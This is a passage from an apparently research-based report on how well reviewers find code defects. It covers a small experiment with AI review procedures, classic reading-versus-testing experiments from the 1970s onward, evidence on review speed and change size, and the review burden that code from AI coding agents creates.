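| 2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
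| 4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | +1 |
| 6 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +1 |
| 7 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +1 |
| 8 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +2 |

A procedure usually found a file's defect in all three runs or missed it in all three, so Kwon repeated the analysis with the file as the unit. Two passes did better on five files, and the procedures tied on three. If the procedures were equally good, each of the five differences would be equally likely to go either way, giving 32 equally likely patterns. Only 2 of the 32 are as one-sided as the actual result, so the p-value is 0.0625 and the difference is no longer significant. In another comparison, of 18 successes with 9, the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.109.

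The second pass may account for little of the difference. In the two-pass procedure, the first pass used the same prompts as the one-pass procedure and found the defect in 20 of 24 runs. The second pass found it in only 2 more. Kwon concludes that eight files are too few to tell whether a second pass helps, and recommends using 12 to 25 in the next experiment.

More runs on the same files would have helped very little. A common rule for the number of independent results that repeated ones are worth is:

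effective number = total results ÷ (1 + (runs per file − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if runs on the same file are no more alike than runs on different files, and 1 if runs on the same file always agree. For the one-pass procedure it is about 0.53, so the 24 results give as much information as about 12 independent ones. Ten runs per file would produce 80 results, equivalent to about 14 independent ones.

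Capture-recapture also works poorly with repeated runs of one AI reviewer. On average, two runs of the one-pass procedure each found 4.7 of the eight defects, with 3.7 in common. From those figures, the formula would estimate a total of about 6 defects instead of eight.

Human reviews have the same limitation. Fregnan and colleagues had 106 participants but only two planted defects, and the file's position had a detectable effect on whether participants found one defect but not the other. Another hundred participants would have made the estimates of those two effects more precise, but finding out how often position matters would take more defects. If five reviewers each look for the same 20 planted defects, the organiser has 100 results but only 20 defects, and fewer distinct ones if several are variations on one mistake.

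## How many defects one reader finds in controlled experiments

A person reading a short, unfamiliar program usually finds about half of its defects. This figure comes from experiments that began in the 1970s, most of which compared reading with testing. They did not establish which method works better, because the answer differed from one experiment to the next. The results for reading alone varied much less. Where researchers gave enough detail to calculate an average for reading, it was between 46 and 60 per cent, although the results for individual readers and programs were often far from that average.

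In these experiments, the researchers had a list of defects before the inspections began, and many people inspected the same programs. Industrial reports usually describe one team inspecting each program once, so readers can't tell whether a good result came from a skilled team or from a program that was easy to inspect.

### Hetzel and Myers

Lott and Rombach (1996), in *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques*, describe an early experiment that Hetzel conducted for a 1976 doctoral thesis. Hetzel recruited 39 graduate students and professionals with an average of just over three years of programming experience. Each person examined three programs, using a different method for each. The programs had between 64 and 170 statements, and their defects caused 9, 15 and 25 different types of failure.

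When reading, participants wrote their own description of what the code did and compared it with the specification. When testing, they chose inputs either from the specification alone or from both the specification and the code. They had up to 3.5 or 4.5 hours, depending on the program, and earned $75 to $200 based on how well they did.

Reading was less effective than either kind of testing, and the difference was larger than chance would easily explain. But the program made an even bigger difference than the method. Participants noticed only about half of the failures that their tests produced.

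Myers reported the next experiment in *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (1978). The 59 participants were software developers taking a course at IBM, and they all examined the same program, which had 63 statements and 15 defects. According to Lott and Rombach, 16 people tested it from the specification, and another 16 had the code as well. The other 27 formed teams of three, whose members read the code separately and then met for up to 90 minutes. The testers worked until they thought they had found everything. (Myers counted seven methods in all, including pairs who tested separately and pooled their findings.)

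On average, participants found a third of the defects. No method was reliably better than the others, though the reading teams took the longest per defect. The testers mostly tried ordinary inputs and overlooked many failures in the output. The readers worked in teams, so the experiment gives no detection rate for one reader.

The program, which arranges text into lines, was a version of one that Naur wrote in 1969 using techniques for proving programs correct. Basili and Selby later reused it but left out some of the more controversial defects, so they counted nine where Myers had counted 15. A person who found five defects that were on both lists would score 33 per cent by Myers's count and 56 per cent by theirs.

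### Reading by stepwise abstraction

Basili (1997), in *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies*, suggested that reading did poorly in the early experiments because the readers had no particular technique. That may be true of Myers's teams, but Hetzel's readers had a technique much like the one Basili and Selby later used.

In their technique, code reading by stepwise abstraction, a reader builds up a description of a program from its smallest parts. Programmers can also use it to prove that code is correct.

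Suppose a shop's specification says that any item costing $100 or more gets 10 per cent off. An order that comes to less than $50 after discounts pays $5 for delivery, and an empty order costs nothing. A programmer writes:

```
total = 0
for each price in the order:
    if price > 100:
        price = price * 0.9
    total = total + price
if total < 50:
    total = total + 5
```

The reader starts with the innermost part, the two lines about the discount, and writes "takes 10 per cent off a price above $100". The reader then describes the whole loop as "adds up all the prices, with 10 per cent off those above $100" and the last two lines as "add $5 if the total is below $50". Combining these descriptions shows that the customer pays the sum of the prices, with 10 per cent off each one above $100, plus $5 if the discounted total is below $50.

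Comparing this with the specification reveals two defects. An item costing exactly $100 gets no discount, which is a defect of commission. An empty order costs $5 because the programmer left out a check for it, which is a defect of omission. Someone skimming the code with the specification in mind could easily misread "price > 100" as the rule they expected. Some later experimenters guarded against this by withholding the specification until readers had finished their own description, whereas Basili and Selby gave readers both the code and the specification at the start.

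### Basili and Selby's experiment

Basili and Selby ran their experiment three times, with 74 people in all. The first two groups were University of Maryland students, 29 in 1982 and 13 in 1983. The third group, in 1984, was 32 professionals from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation who wrote ground software for satellites and averaged ten years' experience.

Four programs contained 34 defects. The text formatter had nine in 169 lines, a plotting program had six in 145, a set of list-handling routines had seven in 147, and a program for maintaining a database of references had twelve in 365. One defect was that the database program used the key "ZZZ" to mark the end of its input, so it ignored a real record with that key and every record after it. None of the code had comments, which Basili and Selby considered the worst case for readers.

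Each group worked on three of the programs, and each person used all three methods, one per program. The pairing of methods with programs varied from person to person. One professional, for example, did structural testing on the text formatter, did functional testing on the list routines and read the database program. Each person tried only three of the nine possible combinations, an arrangement statisticians call a fractional factorial design. It keeps an easy program or a few gifted readers from deciding the result, and nobody has to examine the same program twice. Everyone in a group worked on the same program on the same day so that they couldn't pass on hints.

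The professionals found 16 percentage points more of a program's defects by reading than they did on average with the two kinds of testing (95 per cent confidence interval about 10 to 22 points). They found 11 points more with functional testing than with structural testing. Basili and Selby don't list the professionals' detection rates by method, but these differences and the overall average of 50 per cent imply about 60 per cent for reading, 50 for functional testing and 39 for structural testing. The professionals also found more defects per hour by reading, 3.3 compared with 1.8 for each kind of testing.

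The students' results differed from the professionals'. In the 1982 group, reading and functional testing were about equally effective and structural testing was worse, while in the 1983 group there was no reliable difference between the methods. Subtracting the professionals from the averages for all 74 people gives student averages of about 49 per cent for reading, 58 for functional testing and 43 for structural testing. Across all 74 people, reading and functional testing were nearly equal, at 54 and 55 per cent.

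NASA's own account, *A comparison of software verification techniques* (1985), concluded that reading found the most defects at the lowest cost. This conclusion applies only to the professionals, but it is still surprising because they had mainly used functional testing in their work and had only a four-hour tutorial on the three methods.

The testers again failed to notice many of the defects their tests exposed. In the two groups where Basili and Selby checked this, the tests made 68 per cent of the defects visible in the output, and the testers noticed 70 per cent of those. The tests executed 97 per cent of the statements on average, and the share executed was unrelated to the number of defects found.

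### Which defects readers found

Basili and Selby sorted the defects by type and calculated the average detection rate for each, combining all three groups.

| Type of defect | Defects | Reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Interface: wrong assumptions about something outside the module | 13 | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Computation: a wrong calculation | 8 | 71% | 64% | 59% |
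| Control: the program takes the wrong branch | 7 | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| Data: misuse of a data structure | 3 | 21% | 28% | 27% |
| Initialisation: a wrong starting value | 2 | 65% | 75% | 46% |
| Cosmetic: a clerical mistake | 1 | 17% | 8% | 8% |

Reading was reliably better than both kinds of testing only for interface defects, and functional testing was reliably better than reading and the other kind of testing only for control defects. The single cosmetic defect was an error message that said a word was "to long", and only one reader in six reported it.

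Structural testing found the smallest share of omissions, as Basili and Selby expected: 39 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for reading and 61 per cent for functional testing. In 44 per cent of cases, people doing structural testing found no omissions. Readers found omissions about as often as defects of commission, so this experiment doesn't show that readers have difficulty with missing code, but these readers had a specification to compare with the code.

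One program, the list routines, may partly explain the advantage for interface defects. It contained six of the 13, and three of those six appeared when a list had exactly one item, so a reader who spotted one of the three had a good clue to the others. The professionals also found a larger share of the defects in this program than in any other, and those who read it worked unusually fast.

### Later experiments with students

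Kamsties and Lott repeated the comparison with 50 students in two runs and published the results in 1995. Lott and Rombach describe the second run, in which 23 students examined three C programs of 260 to 282 lines, with 11, 14 and 11 defects. Each exercise took three to four hours. The students found about 50 per cent of the defects on average, and the three methods didn't differ reliably in the share of failures they observed.

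Kamsties and Lott also asked the students to locate the cause of each problem in the code. Functional testing was the fastest method overall, even though testers needed a lot of extra time to find the causes. Readers took a long time to notice that something was wrong, but very little to locate it, because they had already worked through the code. A comparison that measures only the time until someone sees a failure therefore understates how much time testing takes for whoever has to fix the defect.

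*Towards a Framework to Compare Formal Experiments that Evaluate Testing Techniques* (Vallespir, Moreno and colleagues) summarises two experiments that Juristo and Vegas based on this work. In the first, 196 students examined four C programs of about 200 lines with nine defects each. A student's chance of detecting a defect depended on the program, the method and the defect. Reading was less affected than testing when one defect hid another, presumably because a reader can read past a defect that would stop the program or spoil its output. In the second experiment, 46 students examined programs with seven defects each, and reading did worse than both kinds of testing for every type of defect.

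*Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* (Juristo, Vegas and colleagues, 2012) reported eight repetitions of an experiment at four universities in Spain and Uruguay. Six of them included reading, with 348 students, who worked in pairs at one university and alone elsewhere. Each of the three C programs had 146 to 209 lines and seven defects. Sessions lasted two or four hours, and the researchers considered four hours equivalent to no limit because nobody needed that long. Reading found 47 per cent of the defects on average, while functional and structural testing scored 79 and 78 per cent. Reading came last in all six repetitions.

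That gap of more than 30 points overstates the advantage of testing, because the researchers scored the methods differently. A reader had to report the defect, but a tester got credit for writing a test that could expose it, whether or not the tester would have noticed the failure. If these students had noticed 70 per cent of the exposed defects, as Basili and Selby's testers did, functional testing would have scored about 55 per cent. Its lead over reading would then have been 8 points, close to the 9-point lead among Basili and Selby's students.

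Juristo and colleagues also tried to find out which types of defect each method was best at finding, using much the same classification as Basili and Selby. Reading did better with some types than with others, but results for defects classified as the same type differed from one program to another, and the researchers couldn't explain why. So the figures for interface and control defects are a weak basis for deciding which parts of a program to read and which to test.

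### Inspecting programs that had already passed many tests

*An Empirical Study on Software Error Detection* (So, Lim and colleagues, 1995) used larger and much more reliable programs. They were separate solutions to the same problem, deciding whether to launch an interceptor, and ranged from 573 to 906 lines of Pascal. Each had been through more than 1.1 million random test cases in earlier research and still had four known defects.

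Three teams of two inspected all four programs, following Fagan's procedure as closely as two people could. The researchers compared the results with earlier ones from voting, which runs several versions of a program and compares their outputs, and from instrumentation, which adds checks to the code that report when something goes wrong. They state that none of the three methods found more than half of the known defects, using the average team's result for inspection. Each team could have found 16 defects, so there were 48 possible detections. The teams made 22 of them, or 46 per cent, and also reported three false positives.

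One team found a defect that all the earlier testing had missed. The code should have calculated the slope of a line between points A and B, but it used the horizontal distance between A and a third point, C. It used this formula only when the program had already judged B and C to have the same horizontal position, within a small tolerance, so the answer was nearly always close enough. Random tests almost never reach such a case, but a reader can see the wrong letter in the formula.

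### Detection rates compared

| Experiment | Participants | Programs and defects | Time | Reading | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hetzel | 39 students and professionals | 3 programs, 64–170 statements; 9, 15 and 25 types of failure | At most 3.5 or 4.5 hours | Lower than testing | Higher than reading |
| Myers | 59 professionals | 1 program, 63 statements; 15 defects | No limit for testers; 90-minute meeting for readers | About 33% for all methods together | See left |
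| Basili and Selby, students | 42 | 4 programs, 145–365 lines; 6 to 12 defects each | 3.8 hours on average | 49% | 58% functional, 43% structural |
| Basili and Selby, professionals | 32 | 3 programs, 147–365 lines; 7 to 12 defects each | 2.8 hours on average | 60% | 50% functional, 39% structural |
| Kamsties and Lott, second run | 23 students | 3 programs, 260–282 lines; 11 to 14 defects each | 3 to 4 hours | About 50% for all methods together | See left |
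| Juristo and colleagues | 348 students | 3 programs, 146–209 lines; 7 defects each | 2 or 4 hours | 47% | 79% functional, 78% structural (tests able to expose the defect) |
| So and colleagues | 3 teams of two | 4 programs, 573–906 lines; 4 known defects each | Varied by team | 46% per team | Not comparable |

The percentages for Basili and Selby's two groups are calculated from their published averages.

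### Differences between readers

An average of about half is a poor predictor of what a particular reviewer will find. Hetzel's best participants found two to three times as many defects as the worst. Basili and Selby's professionals found anywhere from none to all of a program's defects.

Much of that range came from differences between the programs. The professionals found about 75 per cent of the defects in the list routines, 47 per cent in the text formatter and 28 per cent in the database program. The choice of program accounts for roughly half of the variance in their scores, and the choice of method for about a tenth. The rest is a mixture of ability and luck. Luck matters in programs with so few defects because finding one more of the seven in the list routines raises a person's score by 14 percentage points.

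The inspection teams in So and colleagues' experiment are easier to compare, because they all examined the same four programs. One team found 2 of the 16 known defects, another found 7 and the third found 13. Luck is very unlikely to explain the gap between 2 and 13. The researchers thought the ability of the team or its members mattered most.

Experience didn't explain the gap. The team that found 2 defects consisted of two professionals with four years' experience each. The team that found 13 consisted of two graduate students, one with three years in industry and the other with none. Three teams are far too few to show that experience makes reviewers worse.

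In larger experiments, experience had at most a weak effect on the number of defects found. Across Basili and Selby's 74 participants, the correlation between years of professional experience and defects found was 0.22, so experience accounted for about 5 per cent of the variance. The most experienced professionals, who averaged 15 years, found 5.0 defects per program, the middle group found 4.2, and the juniors, who averaged about six years, found 3.9. Experience correlated more strongly with defects found per hour (0.41), so experienced people seem to gain more in speed than in thoroughness.

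Every group examined the text formatter, so students and professionals can also be compared on it. The 1982 students, who averaged less than two years' experience, found 4.1 of its nine defects, and the professionals found 4.2. The professionals did clearly better on the list routines, finding 5.2 of the seven defects compared with the students' 4.3. The two groups worked in different programming languages, so neither comparison is exact.

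Myers found no large, reliable link between results and testing experience, and Kamsties and Lott found none with either experience or motivation. Hetzel found that results correlated with the number of computer science courses a person had taken. These findings may be mixed because years and courses are poor measures of skill. Lott and Rombach suggest that the estimated number of lines someone has written in a language is a better measure of their experience with it than the number of courses they have taken. But that estimate wouldn't measure how often they had looked for defects in other people's code. Results on planted defects are probably more useful for choosing a reviewer than years of service.

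### How well readers judged their own success

After each session, Basili and Selby asked the professionals what percentage of the program's defects they thought they had found. Their average estimate was 75 per cent, but they had actually found an average of 50 per cent.

Readers were the best at estimating what share of the defects they had found. The correlation between their estimates and their actual detection rates was 0.79, compared with 0.57 for people doing structural testing and no reliable correlation for those doing functional testing. Basili recalled in 1997 that the readers correctly thought they had found about half of the defects, while people doing functional testing wrongly thought they had found nearly all of them. More than 90 per cent of the participants nevertheless said afterwards that functional testing had worked best.

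The high correlation shows that readers who gave higher estimates tended to have found more, not that their estimates were accurate. If every reader had guessed exactly 20 points too high, the correlation would have been 1. Some of the correlation may have come from differences between the programs, since a reader could tell that the short list routines were easier to understand than the database program without knowing anything about their own skill.

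The experiment didn't test why readers judged better, but a plausible reason is that someone who has to describe every part of a program knows which parts they couldn't work out. A functional tester sees mostly correct-looking outputs and has no sign of the defects that the tests never reached. If this is right, the advantage depends on the reading method, and a reviewer who skims a change and approves it may judge no better than a tester.

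An organiser can ask reviewers, as soon as they finish, what share of the defects they think they found and which parts they didn't understand. A low estimate is a good reason for a second review, but a high one is a weaker reason to skip it, because this experiment had only 32 readers, and they had followed a demanding method through the whole program.

### Why the average is about half

The share of defects that human readers find varies widely in these experiments, with no sign of a fixed limit at 50 per cent. The same professionals, using the same methods, found 75 per cent of the defects in one program and 28 per cent in another. The best inspection team found 81 per cent of the defects in programs that had already been through extensive testing. An average near half could reflect the programs and defects that researchers choose, since a defect that everyone or no one finds doesn't help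 them compare methods.

The programs' small size is unlikely to explain the low detection rates. The largest program in Basili and Selby's experiment had the lowest rate, though it also differed from the others in purpose and in its defects. Real systems are far larger, and a reviewer may have to understand several modules to see that one of them is wrong, so these experiments probably overstate the share of defects a reader would find in real code. Their programs also had unusually many defects. Myers's program had about one for every four statements, which gives a reader good reason to keep looking, whereas a reviewer of an ordinary change may find nothing for an hour and not know whether there is anything to find.

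Few studies have used programs of similar size and character, according to So, Cha and colleagues in *An empirical evaluation of six methods to detect faults in software*. Without more such studies, nobody can say how quickly the detection rate falls as programs grow.

Short sessions don't seem to explain the average either. Juristo and colleagues' students had more time than they needed in their four-hour sessions, but still missed about half of the defects when reading. In Basili and Selby's experiment, people spent between half an hour and 14 hours on a program, and the time they spent was unrelated to the number or share of defects they found. A study by So and colleagues also found no reliable relationship between time and defects found.

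This doesn't mean that a manager can halve review time without reviewers missing more defects. The participants largely decided when to stop, so someone might have taken longer because they were thorough or because they were struggling. To measure the effect of time, a researcher would have to assign different review times to similar people.

Unfamiliar code and unfamiliar methods are more plausible explanations. The participants hadn't written the programs, the code in Basili and Selby's experiment had no comments, and many participants had barely used stepwise abstraction before. Practice and good comments would probably have helped. Knowing the code may both help and hurt, since IBM's inspection manual warned that an author's own interpretation can hide a defect. None of these experiments compared people who knew a program well with people who didn't.

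In *Comments on program specification and testing*, House (1980) discussed an earlier study in which programmers failed to find most of the known defects in a program, and argued that generally poor procedures were to blame, not the programmers. Later experiments support this only in part. Detection rates stayed well below 100 per cent even with better-defined methods, but Basili and Selby's professionals found more defects with a reading method they had just learned than with the functional testing they already knew.

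Reviewers' motivation may matter as much as their reading method. After the experiment with professionals, Basili and colleagues made reading part of the normal development process at their NASA laboratory, and were surprised that it had very little effect on the number of defects. They suspected that people read carelessly because they expected testing to catch whatever they missed. In another experiment, developers who knew they could not test their programs read them more effectively than developers who knew they could test later.

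There is reason to expect an ordinary reviewer to find fewer than half of the defects. Participants in the experiments knew that finding defects was their whole task, and some were working for a grade or for money. A colleague who approves a change between meetings, knowing that automated tests will run afterwards, has less reason to read closely. Lott and Rombach recommend that organisations repeat such experiments with their own code and the kinds of defect they usually encounter. The result would be a more useful starting figure than 50 per cent, provided that participants read as they would on a normal working day.

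## Setting the reading speed and the size of the change

The organiser of a review can usually decide how much code each reviewer gets and how much time to allow, but can't do much about how well hidden the defects are. Published advice on review speed ranges from about 100 to 500 lines an hour. In the most detailed records, people who read more slowly found a larger share of the defects, typically about 10 percentage points more, but no particular speed separated good reviews from bad ones.

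### Fagan's speeds

For planning code inspections in systems programming, Fagan gave rates of 125 lines an hour for individual preparation and 150 for the meeting. He called these figures conservative and expected projects to start with them, then switch to figures from their own records. He did not report testing whether teams missed more defects at a faster rate, such as 250 lines an hour.

The inspectors at Aetna, whose 82 per cent is the best-known detection rate, worked much faster. They read 709 lines an hour in preparation and covered 539 an hour in code meetings. Fagan expected business applications to go faster than operating systems, and a design inspection had already removed some of the defects. Still, the Aetna result suggests that 500 lines an hour is not always too fast.

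Comparing these speeds directly with a lone reviewer's is misleading, because each inspector went through the code twice, once to prepare and once in the meeting. At Fagan's speeds, a thousand lines take each person 8 hours of preparation and 6.7 hours of meetings, or 68 lines an hour overall. Aetna's inspectors covered 306 lines an hour overall. Someone who reads a change once at 200 lines an hour gives each line more time than an Aetna inspector did, but only a third of the time Fagan allowed.

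### The limit of 200 lines an hour

Later advice often sets a limit of 200 lines an hour. Some of the best evidence for it comes from the Personal Software Process, a training course in which programmers typically write ten programs and record their time and defects. From the seventh program on, they review their own design, and they review their code before compiling it. Paulk's *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (2005) compared reviews that kept to the limit with faster ones. Most of the students read faster than the course recommended.

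| Type of review | Number of reviews | Detection rate above 200 lines an hour | Detection rate at 200 or slower |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Code, in C | 613 | 42% | 52% |
| Code, in C++ | 330 | 44% | 53% |
| Design, for C programs | 374 | 48% | 67% |
| Design, for C++ programs | 249 | 50% | 57% |

Chance could explain the difference for C++ designs, but probably not the other three. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) reports similar results from analyses of 371 and 246 programs from the same course. Reviewers who kept to the limit found nearly two thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code.

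Speed is still a poor guide to how well any one review went. Keeping to the speed limit accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variance in detection rates among code reviews. Many reviews found either all of the defects or none.

When Paulk used the actual review time instead of two speed classes, each extra hour per thousand lines was associated with a detection rate 2 to 4 points higher. Slowing down from 200 lines an hour to 100 adds five hours per thousand lines, which would correspond to an increase of 10 to 20 points. Paulk found no threshold at which results suddenly improved, and so suggested setting the speed from each person's own records or from a comparison of costs and benefits.

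These students were reading their own code before compiling it, so some of the defects were mistakes a compiler would have caught. A colleague reading code that already compiles has a different and probably harder job.

The evidence from teams is less consistent. Paulk also examined 162 code inspections from a project that maintained a high-reliability system. Inspections that went faster than the recommended limit of 250 lines an hour found 72 per cent of the defects on average, while slower ones found 61 per cent. The difference could be due to chance, and teams may have gone faster when the code was simple, but the result doesn't support the limit.

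NASA's records are also mixed. In *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, Shull and Seaman (2008) report that inspections at NASA's recommended number of pages per hour found 13.8 defects on average, compared with 6.5 for the rest. Among inspections held from 1995 onwards, however, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1. An earlier analysis had shown a benefit in the recent data too, but it disappeared after Shull and Seaman changed the statistical test and corrected meeting times that some NASA centres had recorded as person-hours. Only 23 of the recent inspections kept to the recommended pace, so the analysis could easily have missed a real benefit. These figures count only the defects found, and nobody knows how many the inspectors missed.

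### The Cisco study

For change-based review, the best-known limits come from a ten-month study at Cisco that ended in May 2006. Fifty developers reviewed every change to its MeetingPlace conferencing software in a web tool made by SmartBear, completing 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. In a summary for the trade site CM Crossroads, SmartBear advised reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, for at most 60 to 90 minutes.

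SmartBear sold the tool, which was for lightweight reviews, so it had an obvious interest in finding that such reviews work and that reviewers can read fairly quickly. It also analysed the data, published the findings in its own book and has used the study in its marketing as the "World's Largest Case Study".

SmartBear's choice of measure is a bigger problem than its interest as a vendor. It judged reviews by the number of defects found per thousand lines of code (KLOC), rather than by the detection rate, which is the share of the defects present that the reviewer finds. Suppose one reviewer finds five of the ten defects in a 200-line change, and another finds both of the defects in a different 200-line change. The first review scores 25 defects per KLOC and the second scores 10, even though the second reviewer missed nothing.

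SmartBear interpreted low defect counts in two different ways. It treated finding few defects per thousand lines of code as a sign of poor reviewing when the change was large or the reviewer was fast. But when reviewers found very few defects in changes that authors had annotated beforehand, SmartBear concluded that the authors had already fixed most of them. It did at least check the second interpretation by reading 300 of the annotated reviews.

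The study also defined "defect" broadly. According to Conley's blog post about the findings, it covered any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, which would include a better variable name. Conley also reports that 87 per cent of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects than average per thousand lines of code (KLOC). This figure is not decisive, because a few reviews with very many findings can raise the average so much that most reviews fall below it, whatever their speed.

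The number of lines is also the numerator of the reading speed and the denominator of defects per KLOC. A reviewer who reads 200 lines in an hour and finds four defects has found 20 defects per KLOC. If the same change also contained 800 lines of machine-generated configuration, which the reviewer sensibly skipped, the figures would become 1,000 lines an hour and 4 defects per KLOC. The reviewer would appear to have rushed and found little, despite having read the same code equally well.

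### Does slow reading find defects, or do defects slow the reader?

Even with a good measure, a link between slow reading and more findings doesn't prove that slowing down helps. Defective code may be confusing and take longer to read. Recording defects also takes time, so a review that finds more can look slower even when the reading speed is the same. If two reviewers each read 200 lines in an hour and spend another five minutes writing up each defect, the one who finds two defects averages 171 lines an hour and the one who finds eight averages 120.

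Review speed still made a difference when Kemerer and Paulk tried to separate these explanations statistically. They used the detection rate, so a program with many defects did not score higher simply because there was more to find. They then used regression to estimate the effect of speed among otherwise similar programs. In Paulk's dissertation, the regressions for code reviews allowed for the program's size, the time it took to write, and the programmer's ability, measured by how many defects per thousand lines had reached testing in that person's first three programs. Kemerer and Paulk also used mixed models to account for several programs coming from the same person.

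Controlling for coding time helps rule out difficult code as the explanation, since code that is hard to write is probably hard to read. Programs that took longer to write had lower detection rates, so if difficulty were behind the pattern, slow reviews should have done worse.

Paulk also found that programs with more review time per line had fewer defects in later testing, which we would not expect if reviewers were slower only because the code was bad. But most of the programs compared were written before the course introduced reviews, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of reviewing at all.

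None of these adjustments accounts for the time spent recording defects, or for a programmer being more careful on some days than others. Only an experiment that assigned reading speeds could rule those out. I think 10 points is a plausible benefit of keeping below 200 lines an hour, but probably closer to the upper end of what an organiser should expect from ordinary colleagues.

### Splitting a change

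In experiments on the size and layout of a change, researchers have the advantage of deciding who sees which version. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) asked 28 developers and graduate students to review changes to a Java game of about 3,000 lines. The changes reorganised some existing code and added a new feature. Fourteen people received everything in one pull request, and the other 14 received one pull request for the reorganisation and another for the feature. Everyone first practised by adding three small features to the game, and nobody had a time limit.

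People with the split version reported fewer false positives, but they didn't find more defects or understand the reasons for the change better. The groups, with 14 people each, may have been too small to detect a moderate improvement. The experiment also tested only whether mixing two purposes makes a change harder to review, because both groups read the same amount of code in one session.

Reducing the amount of code under review may matter more. In an experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, cited by di Biase and colleagues, reviewers did significantly better on small changes than on longer, more complex ones. An organiser who splits a 1,200-line change into four parts should therefore spread the parts over several sessions, because reviewers who get all four pull requests together, with one hour in total, still have to review 1,200 lines at once.

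### The order of the files

Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. Fregnan and colleagues studied 219,476 pull requests from 138 open-source Java projects and found that files listed lower received fewer comments, after controlling for the number of lines added and whether the file was a test. The files listed lower may simply have had fewer problems.

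Their experiment with planted defects is better evidence, because moving a file from first place to last cut the odds of finding one of the two defects by 64 per cent. Participants also spent significantly different amounts of time with the first and last files on screen. The change had only five files of 44 to 63 lines each, well within SmartBear's limit of 400 lines, so keeping a change small evidently doesn't guarantee that reviewers read the last file properly.

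The remedy takes almost no effort. The author can say in the description which file to read first, which should be the one where a defect would do the most damage. If two people review the change, one of them can start from the bottom of the file list.

### The workload for AI-written code

Suppose a coding agent changes 3,000 lines and a team of four inspects them at Fagan's speeds. Preparation and meetings would take:

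3,000 ÷ 125 × 4 + 3,000 ÷ 150 × 4 = 96 + 80 = 176 person-hours

That is more than four working weeks for one person. The meetings alone would take ten two-hour sessions, or five days at Fagan's maximum of two a day. Fagan allowed another 16 hours per thousand lines for the author to fix the defects, though an agent might need much less. At Aetna's speeds, the same inspection would take about 39 person-hours.

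Few teams will spend even that much. If the agent produces 3,000 lines a day and a single reviewer has one hour a day, the reviewer has to read 3,000 lines an hour to keep up, or one line every 1.2 seconds.

| Lines read per hour | Hours to read 3,000 lines once | Share of the day's code read in one hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| 125 (Fagan's preparation speed) | 24 | 4% |
| 200 (limit in the Personal Software Process) | 15 | 7% |
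| 500 (SmartBear's upper limit) | 6 | 17% |
| 1,000 (SmartBear doubts that the reviewer is looking) | 3 | 33% |
| 3,000 (speed needed to keep up) | 1 | 100% |

At a reading speed of 200 lines an hour, the backlog would grow by 2,800 lines a day and reach 56,000 after 20 working days. If the agent produced 3,000 lines a week instead, reviewing them in five hours would mean reading 600 lines an hour. That is faster than SmartBear advises but slower than Aetna's inspectors read when preparing.

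A team can replace the 3,000 with its own figure by counting the lines its agents changed in the past month, leaving out generated files and code that only moved. One recent comparison for the reading speed is the experiment by Khojah and colleagues, which allowed practitioners up to ten minutes for about 77 lines. Anyone who used the full ten minutes read about 460 lines an hour.

AI-written code may also need more discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. Rounds vary in length, so this doesn't translate directly into hours. The paper also cites research showing that many AI-generated pull requests get no review.

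### Recognising a review that went too fast

The simplest check is to divide the number of changed lines by the time the reviewer spent. A reviewer who approves 600 lines after six minutes either read at 6,000 lines an hour or left most of them unread. After subtracting generated and moved code, the organiser can reasonably question a review that exceeds SmartBear's threshold of 1,000 lines an hour.

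A slow speed is weaker evidence of a careful review, because the reviewer may have left the review open during lunch. Conley notes that reviewers at Cisco sometimes took widely different times over the same code, so it makes more sense to compare a review with the same person's earlier ones than with a colleague's.

The position of a reviewer's comments can also indicate whether they read the whole change. If a reviewer regularly comments on the first two files and never on the last three, the organiser can ask what one of the later files does and how it could fail. A reviewer who has read it should be able to answer without opening it again. A more direct test is to plant an occasional defect in a late file.

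When a review looks rushed, the organiser should have someone else read the change, starting with the files that came last. Asking the first reviewer to look again is quicker but less useful, because they have already decided the code is fine.

### When there is more code than anyone can read

In a fixed amount of time, a reviewer who reads more slowly covers less code. Suppose a reviewer has one hour for 400 lines and the defects are spread evenly. By Paulk's averages for C, reading everything at 400 lines an hour would find about 42 per cent of the defects. Reading half of the code at 200 lines an hour would find 52 per cent of those in that half, or 26 per cent of the total. The slower reading would be the better choice only if the chosen half contained more than about 80 per cent of the defects, or the ones that mattered most. NASA's inspections show a similar trade-off, since those at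 the recommended pace found more defects per page but fewer per hour.

This suggests that slower reading isn't always worth the extra time, but it doesn't justify reading 3,000 lines an hour. Paulk's averages come from people who were at least trying to read everything, and nothing suggests that anyone could find 42 per cent of the defects at 1.2 seconds per line.

So the team can start by reducing the amount of code that arrives. It can tell the agent to limit each pull request to one purpose, keep it below 200 to 400 lines, and stop when a set number are waiting for review. Of these rules, only the limit on the queue reduces the total by itself. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, whose suggestions included similar queue controls and sending each change to the person responsible for that part of the code. Respondents were more willing to review AI-written changes that had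 a limited scope, a stated reason, evidence beyond the automated checks, and someone who would answer for the code afterwards. These are reviewers' opinions, and the survey didn't measure whether such rules help them find more defects.

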